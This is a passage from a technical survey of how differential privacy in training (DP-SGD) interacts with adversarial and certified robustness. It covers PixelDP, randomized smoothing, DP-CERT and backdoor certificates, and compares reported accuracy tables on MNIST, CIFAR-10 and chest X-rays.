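The privacy accounting for DP-SGD analyses the noisy sum of clipped gradients, but most implementations divide that sum by a batch size before updating the weights. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) showed that this division can weaken the privacy guarantee when the divisor depends on the data. This gap between theory and code affects plain DP-SGD just as much as adversarial training.

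If the trainer divides by the expected batch size, qN, then adding Alice's record raises N by one and shrinks the noise in each update, by 0.002% if there are 50,000 records. A large model has many coordinates from which to estimate the size of the noise, which makes small changes easier to detect. The length of a noise vector with a million coordinates varies by only about 0.07% from draw to draw, so one update gives a signal of 0.03 standard deviations. Over 10,000 updates, the signal grows to about 2.8 standard deviations.

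A worst-case analysis must include the case where every gradient is zero and each update is pure noise. In that case, an attacker who sees all the updates and misidentifies 1% of non-members as members could identify about 69% of members. The stated guarantee limits this to about 3.5% for the run with ε = 1.26 that Abadi and colleagues used as an example. Someone who sees only the final weights would get one such measurement instead of 10,000, and would learn almost nothing from it.

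Dividing by the number of records actually drawn has a similar defect, because the size of the noise then depends on who was in the batch. Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, divided by the sampled batch size in version 0.13.0, by the expected size from 0.14.0 to 1.4, and by the expected size rounded down to a whole number in 1.5. Rounding can make the problem worse. With q = 1%, adding one record to a dataset of 49,999 changes the rounded divisor from 499 to 500. The noise then shrinks by 0.2%, so in this worst case a single update reveals as much as 10,000 updates did without rounding.

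Wang and colleagues also audited the code of four recent private training methods, three of which use Opacus, and found that all of them leaked more in a single step than the standard analysis allows. They used small datasets, which make the effect bigger, because such audits are too slow on large ones. Their results therefore show that the flaw is real, but not how much a typical large training run leaks.

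The pseudocode above divides by a constant that the trainer fixes in advance, along with q, independently of the dataset's size. This division is post-processing, so the standard ε holds. Dividing by the expected batch size also avoids the problem if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record, because N is then the same in both. The published pseudocode for DP-CERT and DP-Adv divides by the sampled batch size, as does the description of DP-SGD in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which appeared four months after the correction.

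## Certified robustness for privately trained models

A better attack could lower most of the robust accuracies reported so far, whereas a certificate proves that no change to the input within a stated radius can alter a prediction. The main method for certifying large networks grew out of differential privacy, but its original form only protects the image being classified against tampering. It gives no privacy to the people in the training data.

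### Treating pixels as records

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) proposed PixelDP in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. PixelDP treats a test image as the dataset and its pixel values as the records. Two images are neighbours if they are within distance L of each other. The classifier A contains random noise, gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and must satisfy (ε, δ)-DP for these neighbours.

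Because DP limits how much the probability of any output can change, it also limits how much the average score can change. The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve Pr[score > t] as t runs from 0 to 1. Applying the DP inequality at every t and adding up gives, for any class k and any neighbour x′,

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A_k(x')] + \delta .$$

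Suppose class k has the highest average score on x. The inequality says that an attacker can push that average no lower than (E[A_k(x)] − δ)/e^ε. With x and x′ swapped, it also says that the attacker can raise another class i no higher than e^ε·E[A_i(x)] + δ. Class k therefore stays ahead if

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] > e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\neq k}\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)] + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

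With two classes, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the leading class needs an average score above 0.903. If it averages 0.95, an attack leaves it with at least 0.33 and the other class with at most 0.19.

To satisfy the definition, PixelDP adds noise to the image or to the output of an early layer. The noise must grow with L and with the largest factor by which the preceding layers can stretch the distance between two inputs. All later layers are post-processing, so they can have any architecture. This allowed Lecuyer and colleagues to put a small noisy autoencoder in front of an existing ImageNet network. Nobody can compute the average scores of such a network exactly, so they ran it many times with fresh noise and allowed for the estimation error. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, their certified accuracy (the share of test images with a correct prediction and a certificate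 at that radius) was 60% on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 8.5 points on ImageNet and 9.2 points on CIFAR-10.

The ε in this guarantee does not limit what the model can reveal about patients in the hospital's training data, because a PixelDP network trains with ordinary SGD. Lecuyer and colleagues describe using DP for robustness as orthogonal to using it for training-data privacy, and Phan and colleagues make the same point.

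### PixelDP in vision transformers

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, applied the method to a newer architecture, the vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector with a linear layer, and combines the patches through attention layers. Standard attention has no general limit on how much it can increase the distance between two inputs, so there is no bound to calibrate the noise to. Yan and colleagues therefore add the noise straight after the linear layer. When they added it after the first attention block instead, training made the network insensitive to it. Accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, stayed at its noise-free level however much noise they added, and no certificate was possible.

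PixelDP's version with Laplace noise failed on the transformer because it uses a conservative bound on how much the linear layer can stretch a distance. The bound counts each pixel as if it occupied every position in a patch, and scaling the weights to satisfy it shrank the signal to about 4% of the noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 28.9% at the lowest noise level, compared with 84.8% for Gaussian noise. With the Gaussian version's less restrictive limit, Laplace noise reached 85.5%. Certifying those networks required a different proof, under which Laplace noise must be 1.47 times as large as Gaussian noise for the same ε and δ, so Gaussian noise remains the better choice against ℓ2 attacks.

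The certificate depends only on the network's scores under noise, so any training method that widens the leading class's margin can improve it. Yan and colleagues tested adversarial training against a control with the same settings but no attack. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training | ℓ2 radius 0.05 | ℓ2 radius 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only, matched control | 45.04% | 32.67% |
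| Noise and adversarial training | 53.34% | 43.37% |
| Noise only, longer training and stronger data augmentation | 57.66% | 45.27% |

Adversarial training added 8.30 and 10.70 points over the control. Longer training without an attack did better, so the improvement did not require adversarial training. Each result comes from a single run of a small network.

On SVHN, adversarial training from scratch produced a network that always predicted the most common digit. Its certified accuracy is 19.6% at every radius because its prediction never changes. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

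### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed the simplest case, in which the noise goes directly onto the image, and found the largest radius that one can prove. Their smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value, runs an ordinary "base" classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. (This s is unrelated to σ, the noise multiplier of DP-SGD.) If the base classifier gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

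$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. In practice one assumes the worst case, in which the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, so the formula becomes R = s·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With s = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is about 0.32. With the same s, the radius is about 0.58 at p_A = 0.99 and 0.06 at p_A = 0.6.

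To prove this, Cohen and colleagues find the base classifier that is easiest to fool among those that give the top class with probability p_A. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image a distance r towards that boundary, the top class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/s). In the example, a move of 0.2 lowers it from 90% to 68%, and a move of 0.32 lowers it to 50%. Any other base classifier with the same p_A gives the top class at least this probability after the same move. Because the base classifier could be this worst case, p_A alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

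PixelDP's condition gives a much smaller radius for the same noise. With s = 0.25, a top-class probability of 0.9 and the best choice of ε and δ, it certifies a radius of about 0.10. The difference also appeared in Yan and colleagues' experiments, where smoothing at the input certified 75.75% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.05 and their repaired Laplace network certified 51.65%. Both had about 81% accuracy under noise.

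Estimating p_A takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, which certifies a radius of at most 0.95 at s = 0.25. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies.

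The base classifier also has to classify noisy images accurately, and the noise is far larger than the changes it guards against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with s = 0.25 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 14, more than 40 times the radius in the example. The radius formula still holds for a network trained only on clean images, but p_A is usually too low to certify much. Cohen and colleagues therefore add noise of the same size to the training images.

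### DP-CERT

Smoothing a model trained with DP-SGD does not increase the training patients' ε, however many scans the hospital certifies. The noisy copies are made from the new patient's scan, and only the private weights carry information about the training patients, so the vote is post-processing.

The difficulty is to train a private base classifier that handles noise. DP-CERT, by Wu and colleagues, trains on several perturbed copies of each record at no extra privacy cost. It keeps the original among them because this improved robustness in their tests. There are four variants:

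| Variant | Copies | Addition to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| DP-Gaussian | Gaussian noise | None |
| DP-SmoothAdv | Adversarial examples against the smoothed classifier | None |
| DP-Stability | Gaussian noise | Penalty on the difference between the outputs for the original and the copy |
| DP-MACER | Gaussian noise | Term that directly rewards a larger certified radius |

All the private models have ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Wu and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network from scratch. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They used three levels of smoothing noise, with the same level in training and at test time. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Clean accuracy was measured without smoothing on the models for s = 0.25.

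| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.25, s = 0.25 | Same, s = 0.5 | Same, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not private | 94.79% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Plain DP-SGD | 89.74% | 3.3% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| DP-Gaussian | 87.61% | 41.8% | 35.5% | 25.4% |
| DP-SmoothAdv | 87.89% | 44.3% | 31.9% | 21.0% |
| DP-Stability | 88.53% | 41.6% | 35.4% | 25.0% |
| DP-MACER | 87.52% | 41.7% | 35.2% | 22.3% |

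Adding noisy copies to DP-SGD raises certified accuracy from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowers clean accuracy by about two points. Neither plain DP-SGD nor ordinary training does better than a network that gives every image the same label, which would certify 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Both score low because they do not train on noisy images, so privacy is not the main reason for plain DP-SGD's result. The table does not show how much privacy lowers certified accuracy, because it has no non-private network trained on noisy copies.

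On MNIST, plain DP-SGD certified more images than ordinary training, with 88.3% versus 83.6% at s = 0.25 and 50.0% versus 31.8% at s = 0.5. DP-Gaussian certified about 95% at both levels. These results differ from those of the attack studies, in which DP-SGD made MNIST networks less robust. Wu and colleagues point out that their private baselines had reached good accuracy.

### Why Gaussian noise does about as well as adversarial examples

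On CIFAR-10, adversarial copies gave the best result at s = 0.25, by 2.5 points, but did worse than Gaussian copies by 3.6 points at s = 0.5 and 4.4 points at s = 1. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the two were within 0.7 points of each other at every noise level.

The certified radius depends only on how often the base classifier is right on copies of an input with Gaussian noise added. DP-Gaussian trains on random samples of such copies, so it directly trains for the accuracy that the certificate measures. Adversarial copies can still help by training the network on harder cases, and earlier studies without privacy found that they raised certified accuracy. But DP-SGD clips the large gradients that hard cases tend to produce, which could remove much of the benefit. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

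Adversarial copies take even more computation here than in ordinary adversarial training, because the attack has to fool the smoothed classifier and so each attack step averages the gradients of several noisy versions of the image. When the copies use random noise instead, a few are enough, and on Fashion-MNIST certified accuracy barely changed as their number grew. Wu and colleagues recommend DP-Gaussian for networks trained from scratch and DP-Stability for fine-tuning, where it had the highest clean accuracy of the four variants at every noise level.

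### Comparison with TransDenoiser

Before DP-CERT, the strongest method on CIFAR-10 with both privacy and certified robustness guarantees was TransDenoiser, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2022. It privately fine-tunes a pretrained convolutional network and adds a second network that removes noise from the input before classification. Its privacy mechanism is designed to reach the same privacy guarantee with less noise.

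All four DP-CERT variants had higher certified accuracy than TransDenoiser at the same privacy budget. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.7, the best variant improved on TransDenoiser by more than 250%, whereas TransDenoiser had improved on SecureSGD, the next best method, by less than 40%. DP-CERT is also faster at test time because it doesn't run a denoising network.

The size of DP-CERT's lead over earlier methods is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues took the earlier methods' scores from Tang and colleagues' paper because they had no usable code to rerun those methods. The base networks also differ. DP-CERT uses a vision transformer, while TransDenoiser uses VGG16, an older and larger convolutional network. Some of the gain may come from the pretrained transformer. The comparison does show that the earlier methods' extra components aren't necessary for good results.

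### Which examples get a certificate

Average certified accuracy hides large differences between individual images. Wu and colleagues therefore measured three quantities for each test image:

- the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels
- the largest curvature of the loss around the image
- the local Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a small change to the image can alter the network's internal features, relative to the size of the change.

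They estimated the Lipschitz constant with a PGD-style search.

On MNIST, most images had small gradients under plain DP-SGD, but a separate group had very large ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the large gradients to clipping, which reduces the influence of rare and difficult examples so that the network never learns them properly. Training with copies of the images with Gaussian noise added generally made the gradients smaller and left fewer images with large Lipschitz constants.

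Images with larger certified radii had smaller values on all three measures, and the Lipschitz constant was most closely related to the radius. The gradient is less reliable because it describes only the area immediately around an image. For example, DP-Stability had larger gradients than the other variants at the same certified radius but smaller Lipschitz constants. These are correlations across groups of images, so they do not prove that lowering the Lipschitz constant would by itself enlarge the radius.

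Trainers can also build a limit on the Lipschitz constant into the network. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) does this by restricting how much each layer can stretch distances. If no layer stretches distances, moving an image by ρ in the ℓ2 norm moves the vector of class scores by at most ρ, and the top class's lead over any other class shrinks by at most √2·ρ. A lead of 0.5 therefore certifies a radius of about 0.35. This certificate needs no voting and has no chance of error.

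The same restrictions cap the gradient with respect to the weights, provided the inputs have limited length and the loss cannot change too steeply. The trainer can match the noise to this cap and skip the slow step of clipping each example's gradient. Because the cap is a worst case, the noise is larger than necessary if real gradients are much shorter. The reported ε should also be interpreted with care, because Béthune and colleagues shuffled the data into batches but computed the privacy loss as if they had drawn each record independently.

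### One certificate for poisoned training data and altered test images

A backdoor attacker changes both training records and test images, so separate certificates for each are not enough. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) treats training and prediction as one randomized algorithm whose input is the training set and the test image.

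Its main tool is the privacy profile, a function δ(ε) that gives the smallest δ for which the algorithm satisfies DP at each ε. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the top class's probability before the attack and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The prediction cannot change if

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1 .$$

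The first term comes from rearranging the DP inequality and is a lower bound on the top class's probability after the attack. The second is a lower bound on the probability that the answer is not the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the top class is still more likely than the runner-up. PixelDP's condition uses the same reasoning with a single pair (ε, δ), which is why its radius is so small. Using the whole privacy profile for Gaussian noise on an image gives exactly Cohen and colleagues' radius.

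Privacy profiles are also easy to combine, because existing privacy accountants can numerically add up the steps of DP-SGD. To cover R changed training records, the method checks each split between added and removed records separately, which gives a stronger certificate than a single bound for all splits. It also corrects an earlier certificate for DP-SGD, which did not account for the fact that R records can shift the gradient sum more than one record can.

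The arithmetic is simplest for Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that splits the training data into N separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. Changing R records affects at most R models. If the noise on the test image has the profile δ_b(ε), the combined profile is

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1-\frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

With 100 models, s = 0.25 and 90% of the votes for the top class, the certified radius is 0.32 if nobody has changed the training data, 0.30 if the attacker has changed 5 records and 0.21 if the attacker has changed 20. This defence gives the training patients no useful privacy, because each patient can have an unlimited effect on one of the models.

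The version with DP-SGD has to estimate the top class's probability over the randomness of training as well as the noise on the image. This requires training many models, which takes a lot of compute and increases the total privacy loss. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, which use σ = 3, batches of 128 and ten passes through the data, a single model has an ε of roughly 0.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the hospital trained 1,000 of these models on the same patients and released them all, the total ε would be roughly 8.

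## The combined cost in accuracy

Private training and adversarial training each lower a model's accuracy. Combining them could lower it by the sum of the two losses, by less if the losses overlap, or by more if each method makes the other's loss worse. Few studies have trained the same model all four ways (ordinary, private, robust, and both), so there is little evidence. Theory for linear models and experiments on MNIST suggest a loss larger than the sum, while results on pretrained CIFAR-10 features are mixed.

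### Four bounds for logistic regression

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, compared the four kinds of training on logistic regression, which learns a weight vector θ and predicts the class from the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩. As in the halfspace results, inputs have length at most 1, a flat boundary separates the two classes with margin γ, and the attacker has an ℓ2 radius of ρ. The best attack has an exact formula. It lowers the correct class's score by ρ‖θ‖, so the loss under attack is

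$$\ell_\rho(\theta)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\langle\theta,x\rangle+\rho\|\theta\|}\big).$$

Training runs for T steps of gradient descent on the whole dataset with learning rate η. The private versions add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of the d coordinates of the gradient. Leaving out small terms, the upper bound on the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{\eta T}\left[\left(\frac{\ln T}{\gamma-\rho}\right)^2+(1+\rho)^2\right]+\eta\, d\, s^2 .$$

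With ρ = 0 this covers training without an attacker, and with s = 0 training without privacy. The attacker shrinks the usable margin from γ to γ − ρ. Privacy adds a term that grows with the dimension times the noise variance. With the settings from one of the paper's examples (d = 10, γ = 1, η = 0.1) and 1,000 steps, the bounds are:

| | No attacker | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.487 | 0.601 |
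| Private, s = 0.25 | 0.550 | 0.664 |

Privacy adds 0.063 to the loss in accuracy with or without an attacker, so the losses from privacy and robustness add up. In the full bounds, they interact only through a term that slightly reduces the total.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that privacy widens the gap between the loss under attack and the ordinary loss, and that the gap grows with the dimension. This does not follow from their formulas, because the privacy term cancels when one private bound is subtracted from the other. They did see a wider gap when they trained networks on MNIST.

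The bounds are also loose, as the paper acknowledges. A model with all its weights at zero has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so a bound of 0.664 guarantees only a slight improvement over that model. The proof assumes that the loss never rises between steps, but the privacy noise can make it rise. It is therefore safer to read the private bounds as bounds on the average loss over the run.

### The same comparison at a fixed privacy budget

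The four bounds keep the noise and the learning rate fixed, but a trainer who wants a particular ε has to increase the noise in proportion to √T. This gives s² = κT, where κ depends on ε and the size of the dataset. The trainer can also choose a new learning rate for each kind of training.

Without privacy, the attacker's cost then disappears, because the first term of the bound shrinks towards zero as training gets longer. With privacy, longer training also means more noise. The first term is divided by ηT and the second is multiplied by it, so the best choice of η balances them. The bound becomes approximately

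$$2\sqrt{d\kappa}\;\frac{\ln T}{\gamma-\rho}.$$

The effects of the noise and the smaller margin multiply. If the example uses the noise that the privacy budget requires for 1,000 steps, the best private bound on the loss is 0.35 without an attacker, 0.39 with ρ = 0.1 and 0.58 with ρ = 0.4. Without a privacy budget, robustness would require only more training time, but with one it raises the lowest loss that the trainer can guarantee.

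Adversarial training also needs slightly more noise for the same ε, because an attacked input can produce a gradient of length 1 + ρ instead of 1. A separate analysis in an appendix to the paper accounts for this, which raises the example's figure from 0.39 to 0.43. DP-SGD avoids the extra noise by clipping, but clipping shortens the longer gradients.

In other theoretical results, the costs also multiply. For halfspaces with a margin, the extra records are needed because privacy and robustness are required together. Xu and Chen's bound for private networks without adversarial training multiplies the noise by the attack radius.

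### Attack radius, clipping and curvature

Hayes and colleagues also offer an explanation for why the combination is hard to train. They calculate how sharply the loss under attack curves around the best weights θ*. In the direction of θ* itself the curvature is zero, and in every perpendicular direction it is

$$\frac{\rho}{2\|\theta^*\|}.$$

The loss is sharper when the attack radius ρ is larger or the weights are shorter. With ρ = 0.1, the curvature is 0.05 for weights of length 1 and 0.2 for weights of length 0.25. Clipping keeps weights short because it limits each step to length ηC, where η is the learning rate and C is the clipping threshold. If the weights start at zero and we ignore noise, they cannot be longer than ηCT after T steps. Adversarial training and clipping would thus both sharpen the loss, and sharp solutions often do worse on new data. The privacy noise tends to lengthen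 the weights, which would make the loss less sharp.

The derivation covers only a special case. It treats a single input and sets the gradient to zero, which is possible at nonzero weights only if ρ equals the length of the input. The attacker can then move the input to the origin, where every θ gives a score of zero, and the model can only guess. If ρ is smaller, as the convergence bounds require, longer weights always reduce the loss, so no θ minimizes it. For any weights, the attack adds a curvature of pρ/‖θ‖ in the perpendicular directions, where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class under attack. The paper's formula is the case p = 1/2. On examples that the model classifies correctly with high confidence even under attack, the extra curvature is close to zero.

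Hayes and colleagues tested the idea by training 2,500 logistic regression models on MNIST with different attack radii and clipping norms but no noise, then another 2,500 with full differential privacy. The flattest solutions came from small attack radii combined with large clipping norms in the first set and with weak privacy in the second. Flatter solutions also had lower test error.

This is a correlation, and a very small clipping norm C may leave training unfinished. A higher learning rate η could compensate, since only the product ηC matters once C is below every gradient's length. The result also differs from that of Hussain and Fang, whose private CIFAR-10 networks were mostly flatter than ordinary ones, although their study used much weaker privacy and no attacker.

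### Four networks on MNIST

The most direct test of the combined loss in accuracy comes from the same paper, in which Hayes and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST in all four ways. They trained the private networks with ε = 3.8, δ = 10⁻⁵ and C = 1, and the robust ones against 40 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, or 30% of the brightness range.

| Training | Clean accuracy |
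|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.03% |
| Robust | 99.20% |
| Private | 96.10% |
| Robust and private | 94.43% |

Adversarial training alone raised accuracy by 0.17 points, and private training alone lowered it by 2.93. If these effects added up, the network trained with both would score 96.27%. It scored 1.84 points less, which is about 184 more mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test images. Adding adversarial training to private training lowered accuracy by 1.67 points. The paper gives one accuracy per kind of training, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain if the networks were retrained.

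The DP-Adv experiments of Thakkar and colleagues allow a rougher check, because they include private, robust and combined networks but no ordinary one. If the drops in accuracy from privacy and robustness simply added up, an ordinary network's clean accuracy would equal the private score plus the robust score minus the combined score. On Fashion-MNIST that gives 95.1%, which is more than small convolutional networks usually reach, so the combined drop was probably larger than the sum of the separate drops. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives 77.5%, a plausible score for a small network, so the drops there may have roughly added up.

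### Why adversarial training helps less under privacy

Hayes and colleagues also attacked their networks with 100 steps of PGD over a range of radii. The curve of robust accuracy against radius looked similar in shape for private and non-private networks, but was lower for the private ones. Adversarial training improved robust accuracy for both, but by slightly less for the private networks. This difference was larger on CIFAR-10, where the experiments used six-layer networks, ε = 8, C = 0.1 and an attack radius of 8/255.

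They attribute the larger shortfall on CIFAR-10 to dimension, since its images have about four times as many values as MNIST images. But d in their bound is the number of weights, which equals the number of input values in logistic regression and is not fixed by input size in a network. The two experiments also differ in architecture, privacy budget, clipping norm and attack radius, so they cannot isolate the effect of dimension.

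Privacy probably also reduces robust accuracy by lowering clean accuracy, which robust accuracy cannot exceed. On MNIST, privacy lowered clean accuracy by only a few points. The limit is much lower on CIFAR-10, where small networks trained from scratch with privacy often score below 70% on clean images.

### Adversarial training on pretrained features

Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiments with a linear layer on frozen SimCLRv2 features also include adversarial training. They trained the layer against an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2/255, searched for the learning rate and clipping norm that gave the best robust accuracy at that radius, and then tested at larger radii with 20 steps of PGD. Here are the results for the adversarially trained models:

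| ℓ∞ radius | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 90.46% | 91.12% | 91.70% | 93.42% |
| 2/255 | 83.83% | 85.28% | 86.12% | 89.07% |
| 4/255 | 75.56% | 77.73% | 78.62% | 83.07% |
| 8/255 | 53.61% | 56.90% | 57.84% | 66.99% |
| 16/255 | 8.05% | 10.30% | 11.31% | 20.67% |

At ε = 2, private training lowers clean accuracy by 3 points and accuracy under attack by 5 points at a radius of 2/255 and 13 points at 8/255. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the drop under attack. At 8/255, the non-private model still correctly classifies 72% of the images that it gets right without an attack, compared with 59% for the private model. Relaxing ε from 2 to 8 recovers only about 4 of the 13 points.

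Adversarial training raised accuracy at 8/255 by 14 points for the private model with ε = 2 and by 59 points for the non-private one, compared with the models that were only tuned for robustness. Bu and Zhang's finding that private models can be more robust than ordinary ones therefore does not hold when both are adversarially trained, at least against ℓ∞ attacks.

Adversarial training, this time with a radius of 0.25, hardly helped Bu and Zhang's private models against ℓ2 attacks. "Ordinary" below means tuned for robustness but not trained on adversarial examples.

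| ℓ2 radius | Private (ε = 2), adversarial | Private (ε = 2), ordinary | Non-private, adversarial | Non-private, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 91.07% | 89.69% | 93.88% | 94.29% |
| 0.25 | 82.69% | 82.12% | 85.20% | 82.91% |
| 0.5 | 70.54% | 71.99% | 71.22% | 63.32% |
| 1.0 | 38.57% | 46.30% | 39.74% | 33.34% |

Adversarial training at a radius of 0.25 raised the private model's accuracy by half a point, which could easily be chance. It lowered accuracy by 1.5 points at a radius of 0.5 and by almost 8 at 1.0. The pattern was the same at ε = 4 and ε = 8. Among models adversarially trained at a radius of 0.5, privacy never lowered accuracy by a full point, and the models with ε = 4 and ε = 8 scored slightly higher than the non-private one.

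One possible reason is that adversarial training and cautious private training both limit the size of a linear layer's weights. In logistic regression, the attack adds ρ‖θ‖ to the exponent of the loss, which penalises large weights. A private model trained with a small clipping norm and learning rate already has small weights, so the penalty has less effect. This reasoning holds only approximately here, because the attacker changes the image, which passes through the frozen network before reaching the linear layer. It also does not explain why adversarial training helped the private models against ℓ∞ attacks.

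The ℓ∞ scores at large radii may overstate robustness. The non-private linear layer, trained at a radius of 2/255 on features that had not been trained for robustness, scored 66.99% at 8/255. A ResNet50 in the same table, with all layers adversarially trained at 8/255, scored 53.49%. A stronger attack might reduce the linear layer's lead. In *ExGrad* (2026), which compares adversarial training methods, a network that scored 53.41% under 20 steps of PGD scored 49.12% under AutoAttack. Bu and Zhang leave a fuller study of private adversarial training to future work.

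### What each requirement costs alone on CIFAR-10

The best accuracies for private training on CIFAR-10 without real public images come from *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023). Its method, DP-RandP, first trains a network on synthetic images produced by a random process, which uses no private data. It then spends a small part of the privacy budget on training a linear layer and the rest on training the whole network with DP-SGD. At δ = 10⁻⁵, clean accuracy is 72.32% at ε = 1, 77.25% at ε = 2, 81.88% at ε = 4 and 85.26% at ε = 8. The last figure is about 6 points below the accuracy of the same network trained with clipping but no noise. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, still describe DP-RandP as the state of the art without pretraining on real images.

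Accuracy depends on the training recipe as well as the privacy budget. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) reports that plain DP-SGD reached 52.4% at ε = 2 and 71.0% at ε = 8 on the same architecture. The paper's own optimiser, which updates only the largest coordinates of the noisy gradient, reached 71.4% at ε = 8. De and colleagues had earlier reached 79.5% at ε = 8 on this architecture with augmentation multiplicity and weight averaging over training.

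Some higher accuracies come with a weaker privacy guarantee. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4, but it protects only the images and treats the labels as public. That would often be unacceptable for a hospital whose labels are diagnoses. The method adds randomness to the network's predicted probabilities, but the weight update also depends on the raw image through backpropagation, so it is unclear whether the guarantee extends to the trained weights.

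For robust training alone, plain PGD adversarial training in *ExGrad* is the baseline, and the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison shows how much the field has improved. The next table compares these with private training alone and with the DP-Adv result, which combines private and robust training.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ∞ 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Private, DP-RandP, ε = 1 | 72.32% | Not reported |
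| Private, DP-RandP, ε = 8 | 85.26% | Not reported |
| Robust, plain PGD, smaller network | 83.00% | 49.12% |
| Robust, plain PGD, larger network | 85.74% | 51.84% |
| Robust, best in Bunzel's comparison | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Both, DP-Adv, small network, ε = 3 | 43.1% | 24.4% |

Private training at ε = 8 and plain adversarial training reach about the same clean accuracy. Accuracy in the last row is far lower, but part of that gap comes from the small network, which scored only 54.6% with plain DP-SGD. Robustness to weaker attacks reduces clean accuracy less. In Bunzel's averages, the drop is 3.5 points at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 7.6 points at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

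The accuracy figures for photographs may not apply to hospital scans. Mokhtari and colleagues tested private training on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased scan a higher score than a healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. Without pretraining, the best private model reached 78.16% at ε = 1 and 79.68% at ε = 8, while the best non-private one reached 87.31%. Features from the DP-RandP approach did worse on these X-rays than simple hand-designed filters. Patients in the dataset average more than three images each, so an ε that counts each image as one record overstates a patient's protection.

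### Recent work on both together

Almost no work from 2025 or 2026 trains one model with both differential privacy and adversarial examples and reports its accuracy. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* calls the combination difficult because the methods conflict in practice and adversarial copies require more time and memory.

Other recent papers measure leakage with attacks instead of guaranteeing privacy. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* tested three defences against attacks that reconstruct training images. The less a defended model leaked, the lower its accuracy under AutoAttack, especially at small radii. Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in newer defences that block the attacker's gradients, once the attacker adapts to them. These results suggest a tension between privacy and robustness, but they do not measure how much accuracy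 a robust model loses at a given ε.

The strongest private training methods have not been tested for adversarial robustness. There appear to be no published results on the robust accuracy of a network trained with DP-RandP, or on the effect of using adversarial examples in its DP-SGD stage.

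## How to measure the three-way trade-off

A comparison of models that are both private and robust uses ε, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is easy to measure, but ε and robust accuracy depend on choices that papers often don't report, and these choices can change which model looks better.

### The attack

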